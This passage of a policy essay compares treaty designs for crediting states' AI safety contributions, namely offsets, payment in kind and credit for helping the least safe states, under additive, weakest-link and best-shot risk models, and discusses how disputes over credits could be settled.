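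*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty in which national safety institutes audit every model above a computing threshold. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, governments must ensure that development pauses. Some earlier proposals would let a joint international laboratory exceed the limit, in one case partly to do safety research. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption. To attract members, they favour trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI. These incentives would reward a state for joining, whatever it did for safety.

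A second account would need better records than developers keep now. Gan points out that assessors would have to distinguish safety research from both capability research and serving customers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research. Capability spillover would remain a problem even with perfect records.

### Payment in kind

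Under this design, the parties set a budget for a shared safety programme and assess each state's share. State A may offer tools, testers or computing time in place of cash. The programme's staff decide in advance whether they want the offer and estimate what it would cost to buy the same thing elsewhere. If they accept, they deduct that price from State A's dues, regardless of what State A spent.

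States will tend to offer what their own companies sell. Suppose A owes $600 million of a $1 billion budget and pays all of it in computing time. The programme then has plenty of computing time but only $400 million in cash for everything else, including the engineers who help hospitals install patches. Limiting the share of its contribution that a state can pay in kind, perhaps to half, would leave the staff with cash for work that no state offers to do. The staff also need to be free to refuse offers, which may be difficult when the offer comes from the state that pays most of their salaries.

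Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides for assessed contributions but has no clause on paying them in kind. Only members of its executive council pay into the regular budget. At first these are the United States and China, which also set the scale of contributions between them. A third country that wanted to contribute an excellent testing institute could not deduct the work from its assessed contribution, because it would not owe one.

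In a statement that Gardels reprints, the scientists at the Venice meeting ask states, companies, philanthropists and experts to support several independent Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, but they do not assess a share for each contributor. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. In time, the same methods might let one state check another's claims about its large training runs.

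The statement sets a target for the funds, a third of AI research and development, but doesn't divide it among countries. It also leaves open whether a government could count research it pays for at home. If it could, the world might nominally reach the target with hardly any money in the funds. Otherwise, a state that already ran a large national programme would have to pay twice or move its researchers into the funds.

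The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closer to a scale of shares. A group of mostly Chinese experts wrote it, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, and it recommends a stronger role for the UN. Each country's responsibilities would depend on its level of development, technical capacity and the state of its institutions, while leading developers would have to assess the risks of frontier models. These criteria mainly measure capacity, which suits assessed dues, but the report gives no formula for calculating what A owes.

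The World Internet Conference group also wants each country's participation in AI governance to be assessed continuously and the results linked to its international reputation. A good reputation would reward a state without lowering any of its duties, so a mistaken assessment would do little harm. But this kind of assessment measures participation and compliance, and a state could score well on both without making anyone safer.

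### Credit only for helping the least safe states

The last design gives credit only for work that makes the highest-risk state or states safer. The assessors name these states each year. In the example, C could earn credit by helping A, but A gets none for helping B. C would submit a plan that A had agreed to, and the assessors would estimate A's risk before and after. A gets no further credit for making itself safer, because that already lowers its charge.

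A state may not mind ranking last if that brings free help, and it may put off cheap repairs until someone else pays for them. A public ranking also gives states a reason to hide accidents. The least safe state may be a military rival that would never give foreign engineers access to its models.

Christoph would spend some of the money from selling permits on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. This would help those countries, but they aren't necessarily the least safe. The most dangerous developers may be in one of the richest countries, and A could well be one of them.

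### What the five designs reward

The next table compares an act that each design would reward under three rules for combining national risks. In the additive column, failures are independent, so hazards add up. In the weakest-link column, the least safe state sets the global risk. In the best-shot column, the percentages instead give the chance that each state's defence misses a common threat. One successful defence protects everyone, and the weaker defences catch nothing that the best one misses, so the global risk is C's 1%.

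In each row, the help removes 0.022 units of hazard. If C helps A, A's risk falls from 10% to 8%.

| Design | What earns credit | Additive (starts at 15.4%) | Weakest-link (starts at 10%) | Best-shot (starts at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offsetting | A helps B and goes up to 12% | 15.4%, no safer | 12%, more dangerous | 1%, no safer |
| Cap and floor | A helps B and goes up to 11% | 14.4%, safer | 11%, more dangerous | 1%, no safer |
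| Separate accounts | A helps B and stays at 10% | 13.4%, safer | 10%, no safer | 1%, no safer |
| Payment in kind | A helps B, stays at 10% and pays less cash | 13.4%, safer | 10%, no safer | 1%, no safer |
| Least safe states only | C helps A | 13.4%, safer | 8%, safer | 1%, no safer |

Under every rule, the full offset rewards an act that leaves the world no safer. With a cap and floor, A's help does some good if hazards add up, but the world still becomes more dangerous under the weakest-link rule. Separate accounts and payment in kind can waste A's effort without adding to the danger. Payment in kind also deprives the shared programme of cash it might have spent on making A safer.

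None of the five acts helps under best-shot, because an act would count only if it improved C's defence or made another defence good enough to overtake it. For defences of this kind, the parties would do better to offer a prize for beating the best existing tool. Under separate accounts or payment in kind, they could also direct contributions to whoever was most likely to beat it.

### When nobody knows which rule applies

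The parties will often have to guess which rule fits a hazard, but sometimes they can tell. For example, the weakest-link rule fits model theft better than it fits accidents in separate laboratories.

Suppose they think the additive and weakest-link rules are equally likely. The capped offset lowers global risk by about one percentage point under the additive rule and raises it by about one point under the weakest-link rule, so the expected risk stays about the same. With separate accounts, the same help for B lowers the risk by nearly two points under the additive rule and leaves it unchanged under the weakest-link rule. A capped offset is therefore worth considering only if A won't help without it, and even then the deal reduces the expected risk only if the additive rule is more likely than the weakest-link rule.

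Crediting only help for the least safe state does best in the table, but the table assumes that A is as easy to help as B. Suppose the same money would remove only 0.005 units of hazard from A. Under the additive rule, spending it on A would lower global risk to 14.9%, compared with 13.4% for B. Under the weakest-link rule, spending it on A would lower the risk to about 9.5%, while spending it on B would not lower the risk at all. The choice then depends on how likely each rule is and how much the help costs.

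Some offsets are safe under both rules. Suppose C helps A and, in return, lets its own hazard rise by the full 0.022, which takes C from 1% to 3.2%. If hazards add up, the global risk stays at 15.4%. If the least safe state sets the risk, it falls from 10% to 8%. This works because a safer state helps a less safe one and remains the safer of the two. A state with the highest risk, like A, could never earn such an offset. The parties would still have to exclude such offsets from defences that follow the best-shot rule, where letting C's defence weaken to 3.2% would more than triple the global risk.

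A cautious agreement could therefore apply two tests. A contribution could count towards a state's dues if it lowers the risk under at least one plausible rule. The contribution could relax a limit on the state's own development only if, under every plausible rule, the whole exchange, including the extra danger at home, leaves the world no worse off. A's help for B would pass only the first test.

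The parties could also postpone the question of credit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers when to relax a limit on computing power for training for everyone. One possible condition is progress in "preparedness", which covers safety research as well as society's ability to cope with AI. The parties would then not need to credit individual states or work out whether A or B deserved credit for a result. But A would have less reason to pay for research, because B would get the same higher limit without spending anything.

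A collective condition can fail in some of the same ways as a credit. Finke expects companies to work hard at meeting the condition, whether or not that makes AI safer. If the condition were a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. Tests can also mislead. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

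Finke therefore recommends setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would spend up to five years working out those conditions, and the parties would have to agree to its proposal. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the arrangement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to do research before they agreed on specific cuts. Finke would have binding limits from the first day, though, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer depletes.

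Credits could follow the same order. States would begin with domestic limits and a separate duty to contribute, and the assessors would record which contributions developers used and what happened afterwards. The parties could then decide whether they knew enough to allow any offsets. Some states might join only if promised offsets from the start, but a promise made before anyone has tested the estimates would be hard to take back.

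### Who should decide disputes

Every state will favour the rule that gives its own work the most credit. A state with the leading laboratories gains from the best-shot rule, and a state that helps many moderately safe countries gains from the additive one. The parties should therefore agree on which rule applies to each kind of hazard before anyone submits a claim. If they wait, they will argue about who gains from each rule instead of how the risks combine.

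In Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that faces a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The executive council can then step in. Such deadlines make sense for a suspected secret training run, but nobody can assess a research programme in five days. The council also acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any finding against itself. If one of them claimed a credit and the other objected, the council could not reach a decision.

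If a dispute over an offset is deadlocked, the safe default is to give no credit until it is resolved, since a mistake would expose other people to danger. With payment in kind, only money is at stake, so the programme could accept the work at a provisional price and correct the bill later. This is another practical advantage of designs that don't change the limits on development.

The World Internet Conference group recommends binding mediation and arbitration, and names the World Trade Organization's (WTO) dispute system as a model. Arbitrators could reach a decision without the consent of both sides. But the WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI agreement would need a way to fill empty seats even if a state that expects to lose a case objects.

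An expert council could estimate how much risk a contribution had removed. Finke warns that governments may not accept its estimates if they weigh the dangers differently, for example because one worries most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. It would be better to ask the experts narrower questions, such as how many developers use a tool and how often it catches a dangerous model. The parties themselves should decide how much risk they are willing to accept in exchange.

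Neither the state that claims a credit nor any state that hopes to buy it should choose the experts. The states that would bear the extra danger from an offset have the strongest claim to a say, but many of them will have no frontier developers and would have no vote in a council of two leading powers.
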